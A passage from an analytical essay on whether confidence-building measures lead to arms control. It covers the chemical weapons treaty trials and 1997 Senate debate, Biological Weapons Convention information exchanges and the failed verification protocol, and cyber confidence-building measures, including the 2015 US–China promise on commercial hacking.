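| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent | 100 grams | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours |

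The schedules and declarations were already in the draft treaty when the trials began, so the trials only tested them. The same is true of facility agreements, which specify where inspectors may go and take samples at a plant. The German, French and American teams each worked out such an agreement from a model in the 1988 draft, and the treaty made these agreements standard for Schedule 2 plants. The Wyoming Memorandum's definitions, data formats and inspection rules also came from the draft convention. In this case a planned treaty supplied the procedures for the confidence-building measure, which is the reverse of the claim that such measures come first.

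Managed access came more from the trials. In October 1988 and March 1989, British officials rehearsed challenge inspections at two ammunition depots, the larger with more than 200 storage buildings. They found that staff could lock away papers, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment, and that inspectors were often satisfied with partial access, such as having one inspector enter a building for the team or look in from a distance. Some methods worked less well. An X-ray, for example, can show that a shell contains liquid, but it can also reveal secrets of the shell's design. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that after two more trials, Britain concluded that inspectors could do their job even at sites that stored nuclear weapons.

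The convention lets the host of a challenge inspection use managed access of this kind, but the compromise delays inspectors. British officials had warned that a depot could ship out large quantities of ammunition in 48 hours, and they suggested sending a team ahead to seal the site. The convention lets inspectors watch the exits, but the host can keep them outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

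The treaty's Confidentiality Annex, which Greco traces to a French proposal of 1989, has four parts, covering the handling of information, the conduct of staff, the protection of sites during visits, and breaches of secrecy. Inspectors may ask only for what they need to know, and must keep a firm's secrets even after they leave the job. A draft classification system ranged from information fit for the public to information that must never leave the plant. The West German inspectors had applied that strictest rule to the firm's papers. But the OPCW is not liable if one of its employees leaks a secret, and in 1991 Greco found the rules on breaches too vague.

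### How much the openness helped

The trials probably made the treaty easier to conclude, because they gave companies and officials evidence that inspectors could work without seeing a production process. They are the best example so far of openness solving a problem of industrial secrecy. Still, they came after the most important change, the Soviet acceptance of inspection in 1987, and they tested a draft treaty that was already five years old.

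The Office of Technology Assessment reports that American negotiators often mentioned companies' fears, but that protecting military and intelligence sites was much harder than protecting industrial secrets. As with the missile inspections of the 1980s, the United States became more cautious once it considered what inspectors might see on its own territory. By late 1991 some American officials wanted a limited right to refuse the challenge inspections that their government had proposed in 1984.

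Other events pushed the talks along. Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s and threatened to use them again in the Gulf War of 1991. The end of the Cold War removed much of the superpowers' reason for keeping them. In May 1991 Bush agreed that the United States would give up its right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty was in force, and he dropped the plan to keep a small stock until other countries joined. More factory visits would not have settled either issue.

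The unfinished second phase of the Wyoming Memorandum is stronger evidence against the sequence from confidence-building to arms control. Washington and Moscow had said that they needed verified data to have confidence in the treaty, but they signed it without that data. Evidently, they either needed less confidence than they had thought or expected the treaty's own inspections to provide it later.

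### The Senate debate of 1997

The US Senate took until April 1997 to approve the convention. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called it "dangerously flawed" at a hearing recorded in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. He had invited the heads of manufacturing firms to describe the harm the convention would do to American business.

One fear was that inspectors, who could come from competing countries, would steal industrial secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment had already answered that firms could prepare for visits and cover their equipment, and that a spy had many easier ways to steal a process. It accepted that the paperwork would burden small companies more than large ones. Large producers worried instead that the United States would not join. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, so they stood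 to lose customers if that happened.

Critics also argued that inspections without a warrant would violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Senate responded by requiring a warrant whenever a company refused entry. Congress later exempted confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests. These changes had little effect on verification, but two others weakened it. The Senate forbade inspectors to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, and the 1998 law implementing the treaty allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If other members claimed the same right, challenge inspections would lose most of their value.

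A more basic objection was that the countries most likely to use chemical weapons would stay out or cheat. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea had not signed. Supporters argued that inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive, though they did not promise that inspectors would catch every violation. They also argued that rejecting the treaty would not preserve an American deterrent, because the United States was already destroying its own stockpile.

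Opponents also had good reason to doubt Russia. Many Western experts disputed its figure of 40,000 tonnes. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, revealed that it had developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks, and Russia arrested him. GAO reported in 1994 that the US arms control agency was seriously concerned that Russia was continuing its weapons research, and that Russia had not answered these concerns satisfactorily. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002).

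### Salisbury and Syria

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a Novichok. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia, which had never declared a Novichok programme, denied responsibility. In 2020 laboratories found a related nerve agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

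Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin bombs in March 2017. Syria took no part in the openness measures of the 1980s, so we can learn little about those measures from its cheating, but the case shows how much the treaty depends on honest declarations.

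Routine inspections have difficulty with such cases because they start from what a government declares. A research laboratory can make up to 100 grams of a Schedule 1 agent a year without declaring it, and an assassin needs far less. Challenge inspections exist for undeclared work, but according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), no member had requested one by January 2003, although the OPCW had carried out more than 1,050 other inspections. Britain did not request one after the Salisbury attack either. A few grams of poison are easy to move in 108 hours, and a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and helps the suspect.

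The openness of 1987 to 1994 therefore produced usable procedures but did not justify confidence in Russia's declarations. The procedures were still worth having, because by July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, under inspection. These included the Russian weapons the United States knew about, but it never resolved its doubts about whether Russia had others.

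## Biological weapons: information exchange that did not lead to verification

When negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, a ban on biological weapons had existed for twenty years without inspectors. President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The three governments had not inspected each other's laboratories before signing, and the treaty gave them no right to do so later. British and American officials thought germs were unreliable weapons, so accepting a ban without verification seemed a small risk to them.

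The convention bans biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vial of anthrax bacteria is therefore legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a meeting report by the researcher Richard Guthrie, explains that this rule covers even undiscovered germs. But an inspector would have to judge what the vial is for. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022, with accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

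Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines. In April 1979 an anthrax epidemic in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the anthrax probably escaped from a weapons laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

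### What governments declare each year

The dispute over Sverdlovsk was still unresolved in September 1986, when the convention's members agreed to exchange information every year. They wanted to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). Experts from 39 countries designed the forms in 1987, and the members added more in 1991.

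| Form | What a government reports | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories with very high safety standards and, since 1991, biological defence programmes | 1986 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| E | Relevant laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
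| G | Plants that make human vaccines | 1991 |

Form D, on contacts between scientists, disappeared in 2011. The other forms have changed little since 1991.

A record 113 governments submitted reports in 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) counts reports from 108 of 189 members by 12 September 2025 and predicts another record. The rise in participation coincides with the unit's training of officials in how to fill in the forms, which may be the main reason for it. In August 2025, 35 members had never submitted a report, down from 62 in 2020.

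Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told members in August 2025 that 65 per cent of that year's reports were available only to other governments. He also said that the unit had asked officials at a 2024 workshop whether they looked at other countries' reports (transcript in United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Of the about 60 who answered, 29 per cent never looked, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and 7 per cent looked regularly.

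Nobody checks the reports because the members never assigned anyone to do it. The support unit has four staff, who collect the forms and pass them on. Feakes reminded the members that the forms were not designed for assessing compliance. They would be poor tools for it, because a government that lists a vaccine plant gives its location and the diseases it works on but does not have to account for what each tank produced. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also point to a lack of analysis and to doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

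CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) raises the question of whether longer forms would reduce the number of returns. Small states already struggle to complete the current forms, and in the same month Bhutan told the other members that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will.

The Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1992, after Boris Yeltsin came to power and announced the end of the programme, Russia used form F to admit to offensive work, but the declaration left out much of what the programme had done. The United States has said in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

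### The tank and the strain

Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of commercial processes unrelated to weapons. In the terms of *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), biotechnology has low distinguishability, meaning its military use is hard to tell from its civilian use, and high integration, meaning so many industries use it that an inspection may expose unrelated secrets.

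Accounting for quantities of material works for uranium but works badly for living things, because they multiply. If bacteria divide every half hour, a single cell could in principle become 10^15 cells after about 50 divisions, or 25 hours. That is enough to fill a 1,000-litre tank at a billion cells per millilitre. A government can therefore keep a few frozen vials instead of a stockpile that inspectors could count, fill the tank when it wants a weapon, and sterilise the equipment afterwards.

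Inspectors can sometimes detect a biological weapons programme by tracking the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq built a plant called Al Hakam to make anthrax and botulinum toxin, but after the 1991 Gulf War it told United Nations inspectors that the plant produced animal feed. The inspectors visited in 1991 but could not disprove this. They later learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial nutrients, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted making both agents in bulk. It denied putting them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. The inspectors needed four years to get these admissions, even with sanctions and powers that no voluntary treaty would give them. Tracking nutrients would also have been much less effective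 in a country with a large drug industry, where the use of 17 tonnes might go unnoticed.

Taking samples would help inspectors, but the sample may be the firm's most valuable property. Since the early 1940s, companies have raised the yield of penicillin more than a thousandfold by improving growing conditions and strains of the mould. A competitor that obtained a few living cells of an improved strain could grow as many more as it liked. In the chemical trials, a firm could keep its reaction temperatures and additives secret while inspectors tested its product, but a production strain itself contains much of the firm's know-how.

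Killing the cells in a sample before it leaves the plant only partly protects the firm's trade secrets, because the DNA can still show how the firm altered the cells. Inspectors could instead use a test that shows only whether a known pathogen is present. Such a test may miss a modified germ, and it may give a positive result for a harmless vaccine strain that is closely related to a dangerous one.

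### Russian inspectors at Pfizer

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet programme. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and the governments agreed to exchange visits. In January 1991 a British and American team toured four Biopreparat sites. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a technician told the British microbiologist David Kelly that staff worked with smallpox, but the institute's director denied it. Only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were supposed to hold the virus.

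Soviet experts toured American sites that December. One of them was Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, who moved to the United States the following year. He later wrote that the tour convinced him the Americans had no offensive programme, but that his superiors still wanted a report saying they did. If his account is right, the visit changed a participant's mind, as Macintosh's theory predicts, but had no effect on the institution that sent him.

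The United States, Britain and Russia strengthened the arrangements for the visits in their Trilateral Statement of September 1992. They agreed that visitors could enter any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. The only stated restriction was the need to protect proprietary information. Visits to military sites were to follow.

British and American teams visited several Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, including Pokrov, where the Soviet Union had made animal vaccines and, the teams suspected, prepared to make weapons. Form G would not have covered Pokrov, because the form is only for human vaccines. Russia then had the right to equivalent visits, and in early 1994 its experts went to a government animal disease laboratory in the United States, to Evans Medical, a vaccine maker in Liverpool, and to two American plants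 owned by the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of the Pfizer plants, in Indiana, during the Second World War to produce anthrax bombs, but Pfizer had long used it to make antibiotics.

The arrangement broke down over military sites. Russia wanted access to more Western facilities, including some in other countries, and the three governments never agreed on rules for access. The talks lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia's main military biological institutes, including one in Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), remained closed to the visitors.

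Britain and the United States wanted to inspect suspected weapons sites and offered access to commercial plants in exchange, though the plants' owners gained nothing from the deal. Pfizer had agreed to visits at its government's request and disliked the experience. Participants in the later treaty negotiations often attribute the American drug industry's hostility to inspections partly to these visits. The companies would probably have objected anyway, since their trade secrets were just as valuable before the 1994 visits. But the visits seem to have strengthened the companies' opposition, so this confidence-building measure may have made a verification treaty less likely.

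### From an expert study to a draft treaty

While the visits were going on, a group of government experts known as VEREX was studying ways to verify the convention. Its September 1993 report assessed 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to medical examinations of plant workers. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could strengthen the convention. In September 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group to turn the study into a legally binding protocol, and the group negotiated from January 1995 to 2001.

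Several governments held trial visits. Canada and the Netherlands held a joint trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, Britain ran practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites, and British and Brazilian officials made a joint practice visit in 1996. The teams generally reported that they learned a good deal from documents, interviews and a tour, even without samples, and that managers could protect their secrets through managed access. As in most of the chemical trials, nobody was cheating or spying, so the results are weak evidence of how the visits would have worked between rivals.

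In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a complete draft of about 200 pages. Governments would have to declare their biological defence work, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other facilities. A new organisation would choose some of the declared sites at random for short visits, with about two weeks' notice. The host would decide how much the visitors saw, and they could take samples only if the host offered them. A government could also ask for an investigation of a suspicious site, but the organisation's executive council would have to approve the investigation.

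The declarations covered many of the same subjects as the CBM forms, and the group had considered including the existing CBMs in the protocol. This is some evidence of the reuse that supporters of CBMs hope for, but only of subject matter. The forms contained no procedure for visiting a plant or checking what a government had written about it.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that no redrafting along the same lines would make it acceptable. He said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would do little to stop countries that wanted biological weapons. George W. Bush had been president for six months, but American officials had also been unhappy with parts of the text under Bill Clinton.

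The objection about commercial secrets was the easiest to answer from the text of the draft protocol. Supporters pointed out that the host controlled access and could refuse samples. American negotiators had helped secure these protections. A visitor might still learn something from the size and layout of the equipment, or from which products a firm was making, but the draft let the firm cover or close off whatever it considered sensitive.

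Military secrecy was another obstacle to verification. A country that studies how to defend itself against a germ learns which attacks would get past its vaccines and detectors, and it does not want an enemy to find out. Supporters of verification replied that governments already declared their defence programmes on form A of their CBM reports, and that openness mattered most here because defensive research can look much like weapons research. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and had planned to make a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax. Officials described both projects as defensive, but the United States had not declared them in its CBM reports.

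One of the secret projects also supported the American argument that cheating would be hard to detect. In Nevada, a Pentagon team had built a small germ production plant from ordinary commercial equipment and made about a kilogram of harmless relatives of anthrax. Inspectors who visited only declared sites could miss a similar plant in another country. Even a secret production line at a declared site would probably escape a visit. If a country declared 200 plants and received seven random visits a year, the chance of a visit to that site would be 3.5 per cent in any one year and about 30 per cent over ten years. With two weeks' notice, the staff could also clean the equipment before inspectors arrived.

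Supporters argued that random visits would encourage honest declarations, which would make undeclared work easier to challenge. They did not claim that the visits would catch a careful cheat. But if intelligence agencies found a large fermentation plant that its government had failed to declare, other countries could object to the omission without proving that the plant made weapons. This would have improved on the existing convention, though it depended on finding the plant.

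Export controls divided the negotiators along other lines. The United States and other members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, restrict sales of equipment and pathogens that could help a weapons programme. Iran, China, India and several other countries considered these restrictions unfair to members of the convention and wanted the protocol to loosen them. The United States feared that it would, but supporters of the chairman's text replied that it left governments free to refuse a sale. Iran and its allies disliked the text for that reason. More openness about laboratories would have done little to settle this dispute.

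Taken together, the American complaints were that the protocol was both too intrusive and too weak. In biology, both can be true of the same visit, because a visitor can learn how a firm runs its fermenter without learning whether it will make a weapon next month. Changing the protocol to meet one complaint would make the other worse, since longer visits with sampling would detect more and also expose more. Critics saw the complaints as contradictory, especially since the United States had asked for some of the provisions that made the protocol weak.

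Most other governments that spoke that week were ready to finish the talks based on the chairman's draft. The US rejection ended the talks and spared other doubtful governments, such as China and Iran, from having to decide. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the members could agree only to suspend their review conference for a year. CBW Events (2025) points out that the group could have continued by dropping the consensus rule, as a number of delegates wanted. The country with the largest biotechnology industry would then have stayed outside the protocol.

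### What the drug companies wanted

The companies' trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, supported the ban on biological weapons. It would accept an investigation of a specific suspicion if firms could protect their secrets and the accuser first had to persuade other governments. It opposed routine visits to plants that nobody suspected. European and Japanese associations took a similar position.

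Besides losing secrets, the companies feared that news of a weapons inspection at a vaccine plant could frighten customers even if the inspectors found nothing. Supporters replied that government drug inspectors already examined these plants in far more detail than the protocol allowed. The industry answered that American drug inspectors work under American secrecy laws and give the firm the permission it needs to sell its products, whereas a weapons inspector might be a rival country's official and had nothing to offer the firm.

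Some people in the industry wanted stronger visits. Drug company scientists who advised the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thought a small team could learn too little in two days, and they favoured larger teams, more time and proper trials beforehand. They spoke as experts rather than for their employers, but their advice suggests that companies could have protected their secrets during longer visits.

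The chemical industry, which needed to repair its reputation after the Vietnam War and stood to lose trade, had accepted more intrusive inspections a few years earlier. The drug companies had no comparable scandal and little to lose if the protocol failed. Many of them also depended on a few very profitable products, so one stolen process could do more damage. The two industries' different incentives may explain their behaviour just as well as the difference in their secrets does.

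### The Working Group and the 2027 conference

For two decades after 2001, the members exchanged their forms and held meetings but did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 they created a Working Group to consider seven subjects, including CBMs and verification, and to recommend measures that could be legally binding.

The group has spent much of its time on the same arguments. Some governments wanted to make the CBM reports compulsory and public. Others preferred to work on verification instead, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), which also records a general view that the CBM reports could not serve as the model for declarations under a verification system. Members who wanted inspections would therefore still have to design new declaration forms, despite nearly forty years of CBM reports. Russia has proposed new CBM forms on animal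 vaccine plants and on military medical work in other countries. The second form would fit Russia's accusations against the United States, so the proposal may be part of that dispute as well as a request for openness.

The group's reliance on consensus slows it down. In December 2025 the convention's annual meeting, planned for three days, ended on its first day. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The United States presented a proposal that day from President Donald Trump to use AI to help verify compliance with the convention, but CBW Events (2025) reports that many aspects remained unresolved.

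By the end of August 2026 the members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the Working Group's draft report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the disputes that remained. Importing and exporting countries still disagreed about export controls. The United States questioned references to legally binding verification, and had earlier wanted to limit the subject to the bans on making and keeping weapons. Russia and Iran had objected to other parts of the package in recent sessions. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

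The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to agree that week so that the report could go to the convention's review conference in 2027. The draft asks that conference to set up another working group on verification, so even a full agreement would not send inspectors to any laboratory. The chairman has warned that measures the conference only begins to study might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

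## Cyber operations: confidence-building measures with no arms treaty after them

A government that reveals its secret way into a rival's computers may lose that access. Many cyber operations rely on a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The attacker writes a program called an exploit, which uses the flaw to enter a machine, and then installs other software to spy or do damage. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it issues a patch, and the exploit stops working on every computer whose owner installs the patch.

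A state can display a missile without losing it, but if it showed an exploit to foreign inspectors, they would learn which flaw to fix and could copy the exploit for their own use. Something similar happened with EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit held by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of a theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. North Korean hackers used it in May to attack more than 200,000 computers, and Russian military intelligence used it in June. Both attacks spread through computers that had not been updated.

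A software flaw can stay useful for years if whoever holds it keeps it secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits in 2017 and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 6 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, so lifetimes today may be quite different.

A numerical limit would also be nearly impossible to check. If two states agreed to hold no more than 50 exploits each, either could delete the rest in front of inspectors and keep copies on a memory stick.

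### What states agreed to share

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three communication links for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data. Officials could send urgent questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled missile launch notices. A secure telephone line, like the 1963 hotline, would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council.

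The OSCE adopted eleven cyber confidence-building measures in December 2013 and added five in March 2016. The United Nations agreed on four in 2023 and four more in 2024.

| Arrangement | States | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian links, 2013 | 2 | Technical data on malicious software, and questions and answers about incidents |
| OSCE measures, 2013 and 2016 | 57 | Views on threats, strategies, laws, terminology, contact points and remedies for software flaws |
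| UN measures, 2023 and 2024 | 193 | Contact points, strategies, views, and advice on training and on protecting essential services |

None of these arrangements requires a state to describe its exploits, its targets or the size of its cyber forces. The full list in the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) is almost entirely voluntary, and each government decides how much to say about threats and its own strategy. The sixteenth measure, which encourages states to report software flaws responsibly and share the available remedies, comes closest to covering the weapons themselves. But a flaw with a remedy is already losing its value to an attacker, and a state can take part without disclosing the flaws it keeps for its own use.

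The main UN measure is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* describes the design that Russia presented in 2022, in which a diplomatic contact would handle political questions and a technical contact would exchange data on attacks. Government experts had proposed a directory in 2015, and it opened nine years later, in May 2024.

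States rejected anything more demanding. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an "aversion to intrusive CBMs" in the 2021 to 2025 negotiations. A few states proposed transparency about cyber capabilities, but others did not take up the idea. Proposals for compulsory message templates and for a council to judge who was behind an attack also lacked wide support. Some governments, including China and the Netherlands, wanted a separate measure on disclosing software flaws, but the final list does not include one.

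### How much anyone has used them

The best-known use of the 2013 links came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Press reports described this as the first use of that channel for a major cyber incident. American officials saw no tampering with vote counts on election day, but the message may have made no difference, because Obama had already warned Putin in person in September. It came months after Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails and begun releasing them.

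The two governments also exchanged more routine requests. Putin said in June 2021 that Russia had answered all 12 American inquiries since the start of 2020 and had received no reply to 80 of its own. These are Russia's figures, and they do not show whether the answers were useful. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* describes a subsequent attempt to establish cooperation, the third in a decade, which lasted until February 2022. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a criminal gang that Washington had asked it to pursue. The arrests were probably the most tangible result of the contacts, but they did not involve either government's own hackers.

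The contacts did nothing to prevent deliberate attacks. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The OSCE had adopted its 2016 measures less than three months after hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, an attack for which American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Russia told the OSCE in 2016 that the new measures proved consensus was possible "regardless of the political situation". The measures required so little that governments could agree on them even while one member was attacking another.

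The UN directory's performance is better documented in tests than in real use. In December 2024 UN officials emailed all 281 contacts from the 112 states then taking part and asked them to reply within 48 hours. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that 179 replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 never replied. In 46 states every contact answered, and in 20 none did. Answering an email is about the least a contact can do, so a 64 per cent response rate within two days is poor for a system meant for emergencies. However, the directory was only seven months old, and the officials had not announced the date of the test.

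Membership in the directory has grown slowly. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) gives 92 states at the opening. There were 116 by February 2025 and 125 by July 2026, or about 65 per cent of UN members.

Russia gave the last of these figures at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. It complained of "dead contacts" and said that some governments ignored its requests for political reasons. Australia warned against using the directory to overwhelm other countries' officials. Vanuatu said that in small administrations the same few people have to answer every international channel. Argentina observed that the directory, which is meant to build confidence, would succeed only if states gained enough confidence to use it.

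Tonga gave the meeting a real example of useful cooperation. After a cyberattack on its health system in 2025, its partners helped quickly because of existing relationships, and Tonga joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. But these countries were already friends, so the case provides little evidence of what a contact point can do between rivals.

### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

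The United States and China tried something more ambitious than exchanging contacts when Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies compete. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. It limited how the two states could use their cyber tools but did not require them to reveal the tools or admit inspectors.

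This promise followed a threat of sanctions rather than a period of openness. The two governments had set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013, but China suspended it in May 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American firms. In August 2015, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions over commercial theft. A senior Chinese envoy flew to Washington in September to negotiate before Xi's state visit. The agreement also created a hotline and a regular dialogue between ministers, so the CBMs came with the limit rather than before it, as in the US–Soviet missile treaties.

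The security company FireEye published the main measurement in June 2016. It had examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The number of compromised networks it saw fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye sold protection against such attacks, so it had little commercial reason to report a decline. But it could count only the intrusions that it and its customers found.

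The promise probably did not cause most of the fall, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye pointed to public exposure, American pressure and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought hacking under tighter central control. Xi's campaign against corruption may also have discouraged officers from stealing secrets for private clients. Or the hackers may have become harder to detect, if better-trained groups replaced easily detected ones and stole just as much through fewer break-ins.

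Hackers kept attacking some commercial targets throughout. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in about three weeks, starting the day after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the terms of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies. According to the indictment, one of their campaigns began around 2014 and continued after the agreement. China denied the charges.

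This relapse is consistent with two explanations for the earlier lull. If China had held back for fear of sanctions, it had less reason to do so once the United States imposed broad tariffs in 2018 anyway. If the reorganisation had caused the lull, theft would have resumed when the new units were ready. The promise probably had a small effect, since China accepted similar terms with other governments and its leaders had endorsed it. But the evidence does not support the common claim that the agreement itself cut Chinese hacking by 90 per cent.

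The experience shows that outsiders can check only part of such a promise. Companies and their security firms can find intruders on their own networks without help from the accused state, much as satellites could count missile silos. Learning what the intruders did with the data is harder. A stolen jet engine design may go to an air force, which the 2015 terms allowed, or to an airliner manufacturer, which they did not. Proving that it went to the manufacturer may require intelligence that the victim's government does not want to reveal.

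### A slow start, or the most that is possible?

In July 2025, governments at least made the discussion permanent by agreeing to create a Global Mechanism on cyber security at the UN. It replaced temporary groups that had met in one form or another since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). The agreement, set out in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), also mentions possible additional binding obligations "if appropriate". People who see the present measures as a slow start can point out that Europe took fifteen years to get from the Helsinki Final Act to a treaty limiting tanks and other conventional weapons.

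Europe's confidence-building measures became more intrusive between 1975 and 1986, as states went from inviting observers voluntarily to accepting inspections they could not refuse. In the thirteen years after 2013, cyber measures grew in number and spread to more countries but hardly became more intrusive. The most important UN addition was a directory of contact points, and the OSCE had already agreed on contact points in 2013.

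More information would not settle the argument over a treaty either, because Russia, the state that most wants one, does not accept that it must wait for CBMs, and Russia's opponents object to what the treaty would say. Russia has sought binding rules since the late 1990s, long before these CBMs existed. In a UN statement, Russia (2024) called a universal treaty the only way to prevent conflict in this field and argued that it would also settle disputes over responsibility for attacks. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by the Russian association NAIIS, describes progress towards binding obligations as the mechanism's most important function. Western governments mostly reply that existing international law applies, and they fear that a treaty on "information security" would help governments justify censorship.

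The technology largely rules out limits on exploits, because an inspection would destroy or spread the exploits it was meant to count. But states could reveal more than they now do through contact lists and policy papers without losing any exploits. The United States has said that its main cyber force has 133 teams. It has also said that it reported 39 previously secret software flaws in 2023 so that the software's makers could fix them, but not how many it kept secret. Other governments could publish similar figures and lose little, so the technology alone cannot explain their reluctance to discuss capabilities at the UN.

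Limits on targets are also possible without access to arsenals. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The UN General Assembly called on states to follow the experts' report on 23 December 2015, the same day as the attack on Ukraine's electricity supply. The outage was obvious, but Ukraine lacked a way to establish quickly who was responsible and penalize them. Binding rules on targets would face the same problem, and learning more about peacetime cyber strategies would do little to solve it.

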